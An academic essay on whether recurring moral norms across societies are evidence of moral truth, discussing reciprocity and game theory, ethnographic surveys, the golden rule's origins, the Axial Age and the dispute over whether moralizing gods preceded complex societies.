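The choice of norm can also bias the count, since people looking for moral convergence usually look among norms they approve of. Watts, Sheehan and colleagues (2016), in *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies*, note that evidence of human sacrifice appears throughout the archaeological record of early civilizations and in accounts of indigenous cultures around the world. Nobody takes this as a sign that sacrifice was right. Watts and colleagues favour the explanation that it helped legitimize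 political authority. Anyone who counts recurrence in favour of the Golden Rule needs a reason not to count it in favour of human sacrifice.

Moral realists often reply that the societies that disagreed were blinded by superstition or self-interest. Philosophers call this a defusing explanation, and it must sometimes be correct. But it also weakens the evidence from the societies that agreed. If bias is so common that a society has only a 0.3 chance of adopting a true norm, each adoption multiplies the odds that the norm is true by 1.5 instead of 3. Five independent adoptions then raise the probability to 46% instead of 96%.

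Linguists can avoid selecting favourable cases by testing a whole list of proposed patterns. In *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025) tested 191 claims about regularities in the world's languages, taken from an existing archive. One of the best-known claims of this kind is that languages with the verb at the end of the sentence tend to put words like "in" after the noun. A simple analysis supported 174 of the 191 claims, but only 89 still had support after Verkerk and colleagues allowed for common descent and geographic proximity. Of those 89, 60 also passed a test of whether the two features in each claim had tended to change together as languages evolved.

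### Shared psychology as a common cause

Those 60 patterns are strong examples of convergence, since languages have repeatedly changed in the same direction. But there is no truth here for speakers to discover, since it is not a mistake to put "in" before the noun. Verkerk and colleagues attribute the convergence to pressures of thought and communication that all speakers share. Moral norms could converge for the same kind of reason, even among peoples who never met.

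Lack of contact between societies therefore doesn't guarantee independence. Two thermometers from a faulty batch may both read two degrees too high, although neither affects the other. Their readings are not conditionally independent, because even if we know the true temperature, one reading helps us predict the other. People everywhere raise helpless children, resent being cheated and depend on their neighbours' goodwill. If a norm appeals to people for reasons like these, finding it in ancient China should make us expect it in ancient Peru, whether or not the norm is true.

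Shared psychology can lead people to the same mistake about matters of fact. The Psychologist describes a study in which Jackson and colleagues searched accounts of 114 societies for supernatural explanations of disease, natural hazards, food shortages, war, murder and theft. All but one society had a documented supernatural explanation for at least one of these. If we treated those societies as independent witnesses, we would have overwhelming evidence that spirits cause disease.

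A false belief can recur across societies without being useful. In *The Agential View of Misfortune*, Planer and Sterelny (2024) discuss the belief, common in small-scale societies, that other people's malicious magic causes deaths and other misfortunes. They argue that this belief is false and seems to do far more harm than good. So even if a moral belief does people no good, a realist can't conclude from that alone that they hold it because it is true.

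But shared psychology is often a reason to trust agreement. People everywhere agree that the sun rises in the east because they have similar eyes, and their eyes are reliable. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, moral judgement, unlike eyesight, would have given the same results whatever the truth was. Realists deny this. Comparing more human societies is unlikely to settle the dispute, since they all rely on the same faculty. Agreement on a norm is better evidence when the norm goes against ordinary human inclinations, which is why de Lazari-Radek and Singer based their case on equal concern for strangers.

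### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations can account for agreement between societies, and they lead us to expect different things, so we need to look at how the agreement came about.

| | Truth-tracking | Shared conditions | Diffusion | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Change follows better information, open debate or the loss of a bias | Change follows the relevant condition, whenever each society reaches it | Change starts in one place and follows trade, teaching or conquest | Change follows particular events or people |
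| **Isolated societies** | They reach the same view if they think about the question well enough | They reach it if they have the same condition | They lack it until contact | They usually differ |
| **Reversals** | Rare, and usually due to bias or suppressed debate | They occur when the condition disappears | They occur when the source loses power or prestige | They can occur at any time |
| **Detail of the content** | The same principle for similar reasons, in different words | Norms that do the same job, with different reasons and details | The same wording and the same arbitrary details | Little agreement in detail |
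| **Role of argument** | Good arguments persuade people, even against their interests | Arguments have little effect until conditions are right | Arguments arrive from abroad, sometimes with pressure | Arguments matter, but success depends on who makes them and when |

Hopster thinks truth-tracking poorly explains reversals and the role of argument. If people discovered moral truths as they discover mathematical ones, he would expect small groups of experts to debate claims that are not obvious to everyone else. Instead, interest groups demanding fair treatment have usually driven moral change. This differs from mathematics, but it is weaker evidence against truth-tracking than Hopster suggests, because the victims of an injustice are often the first to recognize it.

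Of the explanations for moral agreement, truth-tracking and shared conditions have the most predictions in common. Under both, isolated societies may agree, and moral change may follow a rise in schooling or security. The most useful cases for telling them apart are societies that adopted a norm without the condition that supposedly produces it, or kept the norm after the condition disappeared. It would also be evidence for shared conditions if people ignored strong arguments for centuries, until their economic interests changed.

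Neighbouring societies tend to have both similar economies and a long history of contact, so it is hard to tell whether a norm they share comes from shared conditions or from diffusion. Shared arbitrary details can point to diffusion. Two students who give the same correct answer in an examination may each have worked it out, but if they make the same peculiar mistake, one has probably copied from the other. Church and Turing, by contrast, reached the same result in such different forms that copying is very unlikely. If people abandon a borrowed norm as soon as foreign soldiers leave, it probably had not persuaded them on its merits.

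Contingency makes the least definite predictions. Societies that had no contact should differ, but a norm that arose by accident in one society can later spread to others, which hides its accidental origin. Historians therefore need to study the first place that adopted the norm, and ask how easily the attempt there could have failed and whether anyone elsewhere was attempting the same thing.

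## Reciprocity in game theory and in surveys of societies

Some norms are so useful that separate groups might adopt them without contact. Reciprocity, returning help for help and harm for harm, is the best-studied candidate. Game theorists can show why it should recur, and anthropologists have searched the records of hundreds of societies for it.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points (the reward, $R$). If both defect, each gets 1 (the punishment, $P$). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (the temptation, $T$) and the cooperator gets 0 (the sucker's payoff, $S$). Defecting always earns more points, 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they could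 have had 3 each by cooperating.

The best strategy can change if the players may meet again. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play the game repeatedly against one another. Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with 63 strategies, and tit for tat won again.

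In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) also worked out when a population of tit-for-tat players can resist invasion, meaning that no newcomer with a different strategy does better against them than they do against each other. Let $w$ be the chance, after each round, that the same two players will meet again. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate, so each expects a total of $R/(1-w)$. A newcomer who always defects gets $T$ once and $P$ from then on, for a total of $T + wP/(1-w)$. A newcomer who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets $T$ and $S$ in turn, for a total of $(T+wS)/(1-w^2)$. Tit for tat responds only to the last move, so if neither of these newcomers does better, no other can. Both fail when

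$$w \ge \max\left(\frac{T-R}{R-S},\ \frac{T-R}{T-P}\right).$$

With Axelrod's payoffs, the two ratios are 2/3 and 1/2, so the chance of meeting again must be at least two thirds, which means an average of at least three meetings. If the chance is only 0.6, a tit-for-tat player expects 7.5 points against another tit-for-tat player. A constant defector expects 6.5 against the same opponent, but a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating expects 7.8.

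A population of constant defectors is stable too, because a lone reciprocator among them loses a point in the first round and never recovers it. But if $w$ is 0.9, a small cluster of reciprocators outscores the defectors around it as long as more than one in 21 of its members' interactions is with another reciprocator. The model therefore explains how reciprocity could begin in a small band of people and then last, but it doesn't imply that every group will develop it.

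Tit for tat's success depended partly on luck. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The field also favored tit for tat, because entrants knew it had won the first tournament and many designed programs to resemble it or cooperate with it. Its second victory was therefore hardly an independent confirmation.

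Tit for tat also does badly when players make mistakes. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating until another accident interrupts them. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, tit for tat fell out of the top ten. In a tournament of 272 strategies without such errors, the highest-ranked of Axelrod's original entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place. Researchers had trained most of the leading strategies by computer. These strategies seemed to benefit from exploiting weak opponents, though they cooperated with one another.

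Some form of conditional cooperation does well in all these settings, but the best amount of forgiveness varies. We should therefore expect separate societies to agree that favours and injuries call for a response, but to disagree about how large the response should be and when to forgive.

### Moral feelings and the limits of the model

The biologist Robert Trivers had made the evolutionary case in 1971, in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*. He imagined a drowning man who has a one-in-two chance of dying unless somebody jumps in, while the rescuer runs a one-in-twenty risk of drowning with him. If the rescuer later needs saving and the other man returns the favour, each has exchanged a one-half chance of dying for about one-tenth. Natural selection can favour such help between unrelated individuals if they live long enough and stay close enough together to need each other again, and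 if they stop helping those who don't repay. Trivers thought human friendship, gratitude, sympathy, guilt and anger at cheats had evolved to manage these exchanges.

The emotions matter because a beneficial pattern of behaviour is not necessarily a moral rule. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, discusses an objection by the philosopher Justin D'Arms. If people cooperated only because it benefited them, they would not need guilt, since noticing the lost benefits would be enough. Bees make great sacrifices for one another, and nobody calls them moral. Volkov replies that modellers can build emotions into their simulated agents, defining each emotion by what it does, and then see whether those emotions spread. That would explain why people feel bound by reciprocity, but would not settle whether they are right to feel that way.

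The model depends largely on three assumptions. The players must expect to meet again, so a trader passing through a village once has no reason of this kind to be honest. They must recognize each other, or at least remember who did what. And each must be able to hurt the other by withdrawing cooperation. Suppose one side is so strong that retaliation only reduces its payoff from 5 to 3. The second ratio in the condition then rises to 1, and no chance of meeting again is high enough. David Hume made this point about power in 1751, when he imagined creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment. He concluded that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice.

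When the conditions do hold, players can cooperate without liking each other. Axelrod devoted a chapter to the "live-and-let-live" system of the First World War. The same units faced each other across the trenches for weeks, and many soldiers avoided shooting to kill as long as the enemy did the same.

### Surveys of societies

In the largest hand-coded survey, *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for seven kinds of cooperative conduct that game theory and evolutionary biology predict. They used 60 societies that earlier researchers had sampled from an archive of ethnographies, partly to reduce Galton's problem. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and recorded whether each one presented any of the seven as morally good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant.

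| Conduct | Societies with evidence that people thought it good (of 60) |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 |
| Helping kin | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 |

Of 962 observations, 961 were positive. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia. An ethnographer reported that they admired open theft as a show of dominance, although seven other paragraphs showed that they also valued respect for property.

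The near-perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because coders could count a mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval, which made negative findings unlikely. For the 17 societies with no evidence about reciprocity, we don't know whether people lacked the norm or the ethnographer never wrote about it. Curry and colleagues think gaps in the records explain much of the variation in how many of the seven values they found, since they found more in societies with longer records. That is plausible, but it means the survey is better evidence that reciprocity is common and seemingly never condemned than that every society has it.

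They also defined reciprocity broadly, to include repaying debts, trusting people, forgiving those who apologize and taking revenge. They add that the positive kind was relatively rare. The survey doesn't rule out diffusion either, because half of its sources date from 1967 or later, by which time missionaries, traders and colonial officials had reached most of these peoples.

*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to count moral words in 9,653 paragraphs. The list for reciprocity included terms such as "give-and-take" and "reciprocated". The method indicated reciprocity in 74% of societies, but it overestimates how common reciprocity is. In the original 60 societies, it indicated reciprocity in 88%, while human readers had found it in 72%.

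In the 196 additional societies, the figure was 69%. If the computer overestimated by the same proportion there, the true figure would be about 56%. Alfano and colleagues still conclude that the norm is about equally common in both groups, because reciprocity words made up the same average share of the text, 0.14%. Word counts don't show whether people approve of what the words describe.

The individual passages are more informative. One ethnographer of the Navajo reported that people must repay every debt and keep favours in balance. Another reported that the Navajo recognize no moral obligation to return help, although people do give gifts in return. The second account might describe a society that practises reciprocity without treating it as a moral duty, or one of the ethnographers may have misunderstood.

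*Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in supernatural punishment, describes wider problems with relying on such archives, including systematic gaps in the data and unrepresentative samples of cultures. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* adds that theories which aim to identify universal moral foundations may miss concerns that matter outside the West. A researcher who looks for seven kinds of cooperation is likely to find them, and may overlook other things people care about.

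### Experiments in small-scale societies

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers observe what people do. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Purely selfish players would offer very little and accept anything above zero. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies play the game, and published the first results in 2001. The selfish model did not correctly predict how people behaved in any of the societies.

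Offers also varied far more across these societies than among students in industrial countries, who typically offer between 40% and 50%. The average offer was 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who almost never refused a low one. It was 58% among the Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt whales in large crews and divide the catch by elaborate rules. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people offered more than half, and others rejected such offers. Henrich and colleagues connected this with local customs of gift-giving, in which accepting a large gift creates an obligation to repay it whenever the giver chooses.

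Two features of a society accounted for about two thirds of the variation in average offers: how much people's livelihood depended on cooperating with non-relatives, and how much they bought and sold in markets. We would expect this if shared conditions produce the norms, though 15 societies are few for a statistical test. The finding also shows how much a simple model leaves out. Volkov describes simulations in which players demand shares of a cake and gradually imitate whoever is doing well. Most of the simulated populations settle on equal halves, whereas real populations have settled on several different customs.

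### The golden rule is a different rule

Reciprocity bases how I treat you on what you have done, while the golden rule bases it on what I would want in your place, even if you have done nothing for me. In the prisoner's dilemma every player wants the other to cooperate, so someone who followed the golden rule would cooperate in every round. Against a player who always defects, they would earn nothing while the defector earned 5 points each round. The argument that explains tit for tat therefore doesn't explain the golden rule.

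Ancient writers distinguished the golden rule from reciprocity. In Luke's gospel, the golden rule appears among instructions to love enemies and to lend without expecting repayment, and Jesus asks what credit people deserve for loving those who love them. Confucius kept both principles. When someone proposed repaying injury with kindness, he asked how one would then repay kindness, and recommended answering injury with uprightness. Writers sometimes cite *The Eloquent Peasant*, an Egyptian story of about 1850 BCE, as the oldest source of the golden rule, but in a common translation the line expresses reciprocity, since it recommends helping a man so that he will help in return.

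Impartial concern gives equal weight to the interests of everyone affected, whereas the golden rule compares only two people. Immanuel Kant complained that a criminal could use the rule against the judge who sentences him, because the judge would not want to go to prison either. An impartial judge would also consider the criminal's future victims.

The best-known early statements of the golden rule differ in date, wording and scope:

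| Text | Approximate date | What it asks | Whom it covers | Possible contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leviticus | 7th to 5th century BCE | Love your fellow as yourself | Fellow Israelites; a later verse adds resident foreigners | Hillel and the gospel writers knew it |
| Confucius, in the Analects | He died in 479 BCE; followers compiled the text later | Do not impose on others what you do not want | Other people, within a system of unequal roles | None known with the other traditions |
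| Isocrates, *Nicocles* | About 370 BCE | Do not do to others what angers you when they do it to you | A king's subjects in their dealings with others | Greeks had long traded with the Near East |
| Mahabharata | Between 400 BCE and 400 CE | Do not do to another what you would find hurtful | All creatures | Persians and later Greeks ruled parts of north-west India |
| Hillel, in the Talmud | He taught around the end of the 1st century BCE; the text is centuries later | Do not do to your fellow what you hate | Fellow human beings or fellow Jews, depending on the reading | Leviticus, and perhaps Greek sayings |
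| Matthew and Luke | Late 1st century CE | Do to others as you would want them to do to you | Enemies too, in Luke | Jewish teaching, written down in Greek |

Most of the early versions of the golden rule are prohibitions, which a person can obey by leaving others alone, but Leviticus and the gospels require active love or help. Isocrates wrote his version as a king's instructions to his subjects, and the Mahabharata connects the rule with not harming living things.

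The six texts in the table represent fewer than six independent discoveries. The Jewish and Christian versions belong to one tradition, which had contact with the Greeks. The classicist Albrecht Dihle argued in 1962 that the rule had reached Judaism from Greek popular ethics, which would make Hillel's wording a borrowing even though Leviticus is older. In *Was There Ever an Axial Age?*, Whitehouse, François and colleagues cite archaeological and historical evidence of sustained connections among Anatolia, the Levant, North Africa, the Mediterranean and south-western Asia. At its height, the Persian Empire ruled Judea, the Greek cities of Anatolia and part of the Indus valley.

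No text shows the rule travelling from Greece or Judea to India, and its connection with non-violence in India is distinctive, so an independent Indian origin is quite likely. The Chinese case is stronger, since Confucius lived more than three centuries before regular trade across Central Asia. Two origins are therefore difficult to dispute, one in China and one farther west, and there may be as many as four. This is a respectable result by the standards for scientific multiples, but only if we describe the rule loosely. The reasons given for it ranged from divine command to royal advice. This variety fits the view that shared conditions produced the rule somewhat better than the view that people were tracking a moral truth.

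The surveys offer no comparable support for impartial concern. Curry and colleagues counted favoring one's family and group as cooperative, and found no society that thought it bad. The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on their work, mentioned utilitarian friends who give kinship no special moral weight. Curry and colleagues replied that such people are outliers, and that new moral rules of this kind may fail because they are not stable solutions to any problem of cooperation. *Moral Universalism*, which draws on nationally representative surveys of 64,000 people in 60 countries, reports large differences both within and between countries in how much people think strangers should count.

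### Whether usefulness explains reciprocity away

Cofnas's debunking explanation of the golden rule also applies to reciprocity, since groups would find reciprocity useful whether or not there were independent moral truths. Whitehouse and colleagues similarly trace the seven cooperative rules to psychological predispositions and cultural practices that evolved to solve problems of collective action. The objection is stronger here than against the golden rule, because the mathematics shows exactly how reciprocity benefits those who practice it.

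Some moral realists accept the explanation but deny that it debunks anything. *The promises and pitfalls of cooperation centred approaches to morality* names David Copp, Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser among those who have proposed that moral facts are grounded in facts about cooperation. If solving a cooperation problem is part of what makes a norm right, then people who adopt reciprocity because it solves such a problem are responding to part of what makes it right.

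The philosopher Sharon Street posed what she called a Darwinian dilemma. Either evolution shaped moral judgement without regard to moral truth, so our judgements would be accurate only by coincidence, or it favoured people who could perceive moral truths, a claim that adds nothing to a biologist's explanation. The cooperation view would answer the dilemma, because it takes moral facts to be facts about what helps groups cooperate, and the biologist's explanation already includes those.

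Reciprocity would then be more like the wheel than like calculus. Separate peoples made wheels because wheels work, which is true whatever anyone thinks. A critic can agree that reciprocity works and still ask why that makes it right. The critic and those who consider reciprocity a moral discovery both expect the norm to recur in the same places, so further surveys can't settle their disagreement.

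We can still examine whether "right" and "good for cooperation" coincide. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also responding to Curry and colleagues, give the example of bans on selling kidneys, which prevent exchanges that could benefit both parties. Bloom points out that people everywhere condemn some sexual acts and care how others treat the dead. Curry and colleagues answer that many such rules may turn out to serve cooperation, for example by preventing infection. That may be true of rules about corpses, but if the theory's defenders can find a cooperative purpose for any rule, the theory becomes hard to test.

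Revenge is a more serious problem for the realist reply. Curry and colleagues cite earlier databases in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed taking revenge, and 90 of 168 regarded vengeance by a victim's relatives as legitimate. In 38 of those 90 it was a moral duty. Alfano and colleagues quote an ethnographer who says that murder was the appropriate response to a serious insult among the Pashtun. Retaliation is what makes tit for tat stable, so a theorist can't easily treat these customs as unrelated to reciprocity. A realist can say that feuds are poor solutions, and that courts and compensation deter injury with fewer deaths. But this implies that many societies settled on the wrong norm, and that its recurrence shows only that it worked well enough to last.

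Reciprocity also leaves people out. Alfano and colleagues quote a report that Bedouin regarded stealing an enemy's cattle as something to be proud of. A group can solve its own cooperation problems very well if its members deal fairly with one another but raid their neighbours, at least while the neighbours are too weak to strike back. Realists can reply that the relevant problem is cooperation among all human beings. But the prisoner's dilemma gives the stronger group no reason to accept that aim, so realists need a separate argument for including outsiders.

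## Universalist ethics and moralizing religion in ancient history

In the first millennium BCE, thinkers in several parts of Eurasia taught that moral concern should reach beyond family, tribe and city. Jeremiah, the Buddha, Confucius and Plato lived within about three centuries of one another, and as far as anyone knows, none of them had heard of the others. If they reached the same principle independently, it would be the most impressive known case of independent moral discovery.

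### The moral revolution and the Axial Age

The Scottish folklorist John Stuart-Glennie drew attention to this coincidence in 1873 and called it the "Moral Revolution". Halton (2017) recovered his largely forgotten theory in *Sociology's missed opportunity*. Stuart-Glennie dated the revolution to the sixth century BCE, or more exactly to between 550 and 450 BCE. He thought that people in China, India, Persia, Palestine and Greece had rebelled against old religions of custom and outward observance and turned to new religions of conscience. He saw similar changes in Egypt and Italy.

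The German philosopher Karl Jaspers published his theory of the Axial Age in 1949. He named the same five main regions but gave a longer period, 800 to 200 BCE. In his view, people in this period first became conscious of themselves and their limits, asked radical questions about existence, and looked for liberation or redemption. He wrote that this happened almost simultaneously, "without any one of these regions knowing the others".

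The theory is itself close to being a multiple discovery. Jaspers did not know Stuart-Glennie's work, and Stuart-Glennie did not know that the French scholar Anquetil-Duperron had briefly noted the same facts in 1771. But the two theories differ, much as those of Kuhn's pioneers of energy conservation did. Stuart-Glennie gave great weight to material conditions and saw the revolution as one stage in people's changing understanding of nature, while Jaspers played down material causes and saw the Axial Age as the turning point of all history. Lidz (2018), in *Context and Meaning of the Axial Age Concept*, welcomes the revival of Stuart-Glennie but credits Jaspers, who built on the sociologist Max Weber, as the source of much current research.

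### How universal the teachings were

The sociologist Robert Bellah defined the Axial Age partly by the first appearance of a universally egalitarian ethic, but the period's doctrines were less universal than this suggests. In *A Systematic Assessment of “Axial Age” Proposals Using Global Comparative Historical Evidence*, Mullins, Hoyer and colleagues (2018) agree that the new doctrines made stronger claims of equality than most earlier ones, but point out that none of the Axial Age societies gave women equal legal rights or status.

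| Region | Some figures Jaspers named | How far the teaching extended | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Confucius, Laozi, Mozi | One moral code for all people; in Mozi, equal concern for everyone | Confucians ranked rulers above subjects and men above women |
| India | The Buddha | Anyone could reach enlightenment, whatever their class or people | Early Buddhists accepted the distinction between rulers and ruled |
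| Iran | Zarathustra | Each person was responsible for choosing good over evil | Persian rulers used the religion to justify inequality |
| Palestine | Elijah, Isaiah, Jeremiah | In later parts of Isaiah, one God for all nations | Foreigners had to accept the covenant |
| Greece | Homer, Heraclitus, Plato | In Plato, restraint in war between Greek cities | Greeks could go on fighting foreigners as harshly as before |

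Two texts show the differences more clearly. In the Metta Sutta, an early Buddhist discourse on kindness, the Buddha teaches his followers to feel boundless goodwill towards all living beings, Buddhist or not, as a mother protects her only child. In chapter 56 of Isaiah, which most scholars date to after the Judeans' exile in Babylon, God promises to welcome any foreigners to his temple, but only if they keep the sabbath and hold to the covenant. The Buddha's teaching is wider, but it concerns a state of mind, which a king could cultivate without changing any laws.

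The historian Peter Turchin, replying to a reader of his blog post *Does Affluence Lead to Asceticism?*, describes the Axial religions as extending morality from people of the same ethnic group to everyone of the same religion. That fits Isaiah well. This was a large extension, but universalism goes further and includes people who never convert. Among the five regions, the closest match is between the Buddha's goodwill and Mozi's impartial concern. The two men lived within about a century of each other, on opposite sides of the Himalayas. Even they gave different reasons, with Mozi appealing to the will of Heaven and the Buddha to the ending of suffering.

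Widening moral concern in one direction could also mean narrowing it in another. Gene Anderson, the reader Turchin was replying to, had objected that all religions teach morality, and that the new ones largely gave up an older respect for animals and trees as persons. The Metta Sutta is an exception with regard to animals. But Anderson is right to warn that modern scholars may recognize a moral breakthrough most easily when an ancient teacher sounds like them.

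### How wide a period counts as simultaneous

Later scholars have proposed dates that average 770 to 110 BCE, close to Jaspers's own. But some start the age as early as 1400 BCE to include the Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten, who promoted the worship of a single sun god in the fourteenth century BCE. Some end it as late as 650 CE to include Muhammad. The American writer Lewis Mumford's version of the age lasts 1,250 years, while the shortest version lasts 200.

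With a range this wide, simultaneity is easy to find. If each of the five regions had one moral breakthrough at a random time between 1400 BCE and 650 CE, the chance that all five came between 800 and 200 BCE would be about 0.2%, and we would want an explanation. But if each region had five episodes, at random times, that a sympathetic historian might count as its breakthrough, the chance that every region had at least one in those six centuries would be 38%. A match is even easier to find because scholars chose the six centuries after seeing when the famous teachers lived. The philosopher Eric Voegelin made a related complaint in 1974, that Jaspers could treat these centuries as the great epoch of history only by denying that earlier and later spiritual outbursts were epochal too.

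The dates also depend on whether we count ideas or institutions, because the founding ideas arose fairly close together in time but states adopted them much further apart. The Buddha probably taught in the fifth century BCE, but his teaching first gained the support of a great empire under Ashoka, who reigned from 268 to 232 BCE. Confucius died in 479 BCE, and his philosophy became the official ideology of China only under the Han dynasty, at the very end of Jaspers's period or after it.

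### The Seshat survey

Mullins and colleagues tested the theory with Seshat, a database of information about past societies, coded by researchers and reviewed by specialists. They compared Jaspers's five regions with five others: Egypt, Turkey, Italy, Cambodia and Japan. For each century from the third millennium BCE to the second millennium CE, they recorded whether each of twelve traits was present. Four traits concerned morality and religion: moral norms, punishment by gods or religious authorities for breaking them, all-knowing gods who cared about conduct, and encouragement to help others. Three concerned equality, including whether people regarded the ruler as a god. Five concerned law and government, such as a formal legal code and limits on the ruler's power.

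If Jaspers was right, the traits should appear together, in his five regions, in the middle of the first millennium BCE. Mullins and colleagues found that important ones had appeared elsewhere in Afro-Eurasia hundreds and sometimes thousands of years earlier. By the end of the third millennium BCE, Egyptians had the concept of *ma'at*, a cosmic order that included justice and fairness, and believed that gods judged the dead. The Hittites, in what is now Turkey, may have connected moral norms with divine punishment by the middle of the second millennium. The Šurpu, a Mesopotamian ritual text probably compiled late in that millennium, lists moral offences to avoid. About six centuries before Confucius, kings of China's Shang dynasty tried to discover the will of the high god Di and adjust their conduct to it. Of Jaspers's five regions, only Greece lacked a fairly strong moralizing ideology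 before the Axial Age began.

The traits also did not appear together. The Roman Republic limited its leaders' power before Greek philosophy became popular there, and those limits had weakened by the time Rome became Christian. China's first emperor introduced the idea of a divine ruler in the third century BCE, when rulers would have been expected to abandon it. In Japan, Buddhism spread while people continued to regard the ruler as divine.

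This is strong evidence against a single package of changes, but weaker evidence that universalism was old, because the coding was too coarse to detect universalism. A society counted as having moral norms if its religion or philosophy contained any explicit rules of good conduct, and Mullins and colleagues concede that it is hard to imagine a society without them. A society counted as encouraging people to help others whether the help was for fellow believers, fellow citizens or all humanity, and building a public road also counted. A society could therefore have all twelve traits and no concern for foreigners, so the survey does not rule out that Mozi and the Buddha taught something new.

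Belief in a higher reality by which people could judge their rulers is also said to have been new in the first millennium BCE. Abrutyn (2021), in *Reconceptualizing the Axial Age as the Re-emergence of Transcendence*, considers it an open question how new it was.

### Affluence and the new religions

Baumard, Hyafil and colleagues (2015), in *Increased affluence explains the emergence of ascetic wisdoms and moralizing religions*, proposed prosperity as the shared condition that produced similar religions in different places. They narrowed the Axial Age to between 500 and 300 BCE and to three regions: the Yangtze and Yellow River valleys, the Ganges valley and the eastern Mediterranean. The new traditions there, including Buddhism, Daoism and Stoicism, all valued self-discipline and restraint.

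Baumard and colleagues measured prosperity by energy capture, the total energy a society obtains per person from food, animal feed, fuel and raw materials. Food for people is a small part of this total, since an adult eats roughly 2,000 to 2,500 kilocalories a day. In their statistical model, moralizing religions appeared abruptly once energy capture reached about 20,000 kilocalories per person per day. Baumard said that earlier societies, such as those of the Sumerians and Egyptians, never exceeded 15,000, according to Scientific American's *Did Affluence Spur the Rise of Modern Religions?* Energy capture accounted for the timing of the new religions, but political complexity and population size did not.

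Their psychological explanation draws on life history theory, which concerns how organisms divide their effort between immediate and long-term needs. People who may starve next month take what they can get now, while people who feel secure are freer to plan, control themselves and cooperate, and a religion of self-restraint begins to appeal to them.

Turchin welcomed the attempt to test rival theories on historical data but thought the data could not support the conclusion. The sample covered eight advanced ancient societies, only three of which counted as having made the breakthrough, all at about the same time. With so few cases, anything else that reached those three regions in the same centuries would fit the data about as well. The anthropologist David Graeber, for instance, connected the new religions with coins, which people there began to use at about that time.

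Turchin also objected that Baumard and colleagues had left out Zoroastrianism and Egypt. Egypt is an especially serious problem for their argument. If its religion was already moralizing in the third millennium BCE, then moralizing religion arose among people with less than 15,000 kilocalories a day, and there was no threshold at 20,000. The energy figures are also uncertain. They come from the historian Ian Morris, one of Baumard's co-authors, who has called them tentative.

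The timing is doubtful. Edward Slingerland, a scholar of early China quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Wealth may have driven the rise of moralizing religions* (2014), said that much of the moralizing in China was arguably older, while in Arabia it came only in about the seventh century CE. Prosperity might also be an effect of moralizing religion rather than its cause. The biologist Bernard Crespi suggested to Scientific American that religion made people more cooperative, and cooperation made them richer. The anthropologist Scott Atran, in a comment on Turchin's post, found it puzzling that the poorest societies today are the most concerned with moralizing religion. Baumard could answer that people needed prosperity to invent such religions but not to adopt them. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory depend even more on three cases.

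### Did moralizing gods come before large societies?

Ara Norenzayan's Big Gods hypothesis is that fear of watchful gods made large societies possible. In early versions, belief in such gods caused the initial growth of these societies, while in later versions it helped them hold together and expand once they were large.

Whitehouse, François and colleagues reported in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (*Nature*, 2019) that moralizing gods usually appeared only after a society had passed about a million people. They used Seshat records of 414 societies in 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They also found that standardized rituals generally came before the gods, and therefore suggested that shared ritual mattered more than belief in the early growth of societies. Previous research had been divided. They noted that studies of the Austronesian-speaking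 peoples and of Viking-age Scandinavia had put supernatural punishment before complex societies.

Whitehouse and colleagues' result depended on how they treated missing data. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2019), in *Corrected analyses show that moralizing gods precede complex societies*, found that 490 of the 801 observations of moralizing gods (61%) were "unknown" in the database. Whitehouse and colleagues had changed all of these to "absent" before the analysis and did not mention this in their description of the method. The unknown cases had an average population of about 7,000 and no writing, while the known cases had an average population of 3.9 million and nearly always had writing. Counting the unknown cases as absences therefore made it almost certain that moralizing gods would seem to arrive with large populations.

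In Hawaii, for example, archaeologists can estimate the past population from physical remains, but the record of gods who care about morality begins only with the arrival of literate Europeans. Hawaiians had probably believed in such gods long before. When Beheim and colleagues dated the first appearance of moralizing gods just one century earlier in every region, the order reversed. When they left out the unknown cases instead, they estimated that the gods had appeared about 960 years before anyone recorded them.

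Beheim and colleagues acknowledged that these corrections do not establish the opposite conclusion. By their own figures, the whole dataset contained only about ten confirmed absences. With so few cases lacking a belief, no statistical method can do much to date its beginning. They also found errors in the coding. More than two thirds of the Chinese entries on religion and ritual disagreed with those in another database, to which several of the critics contribute. Norenzayan was also one of the critics, so neither side was neutral.

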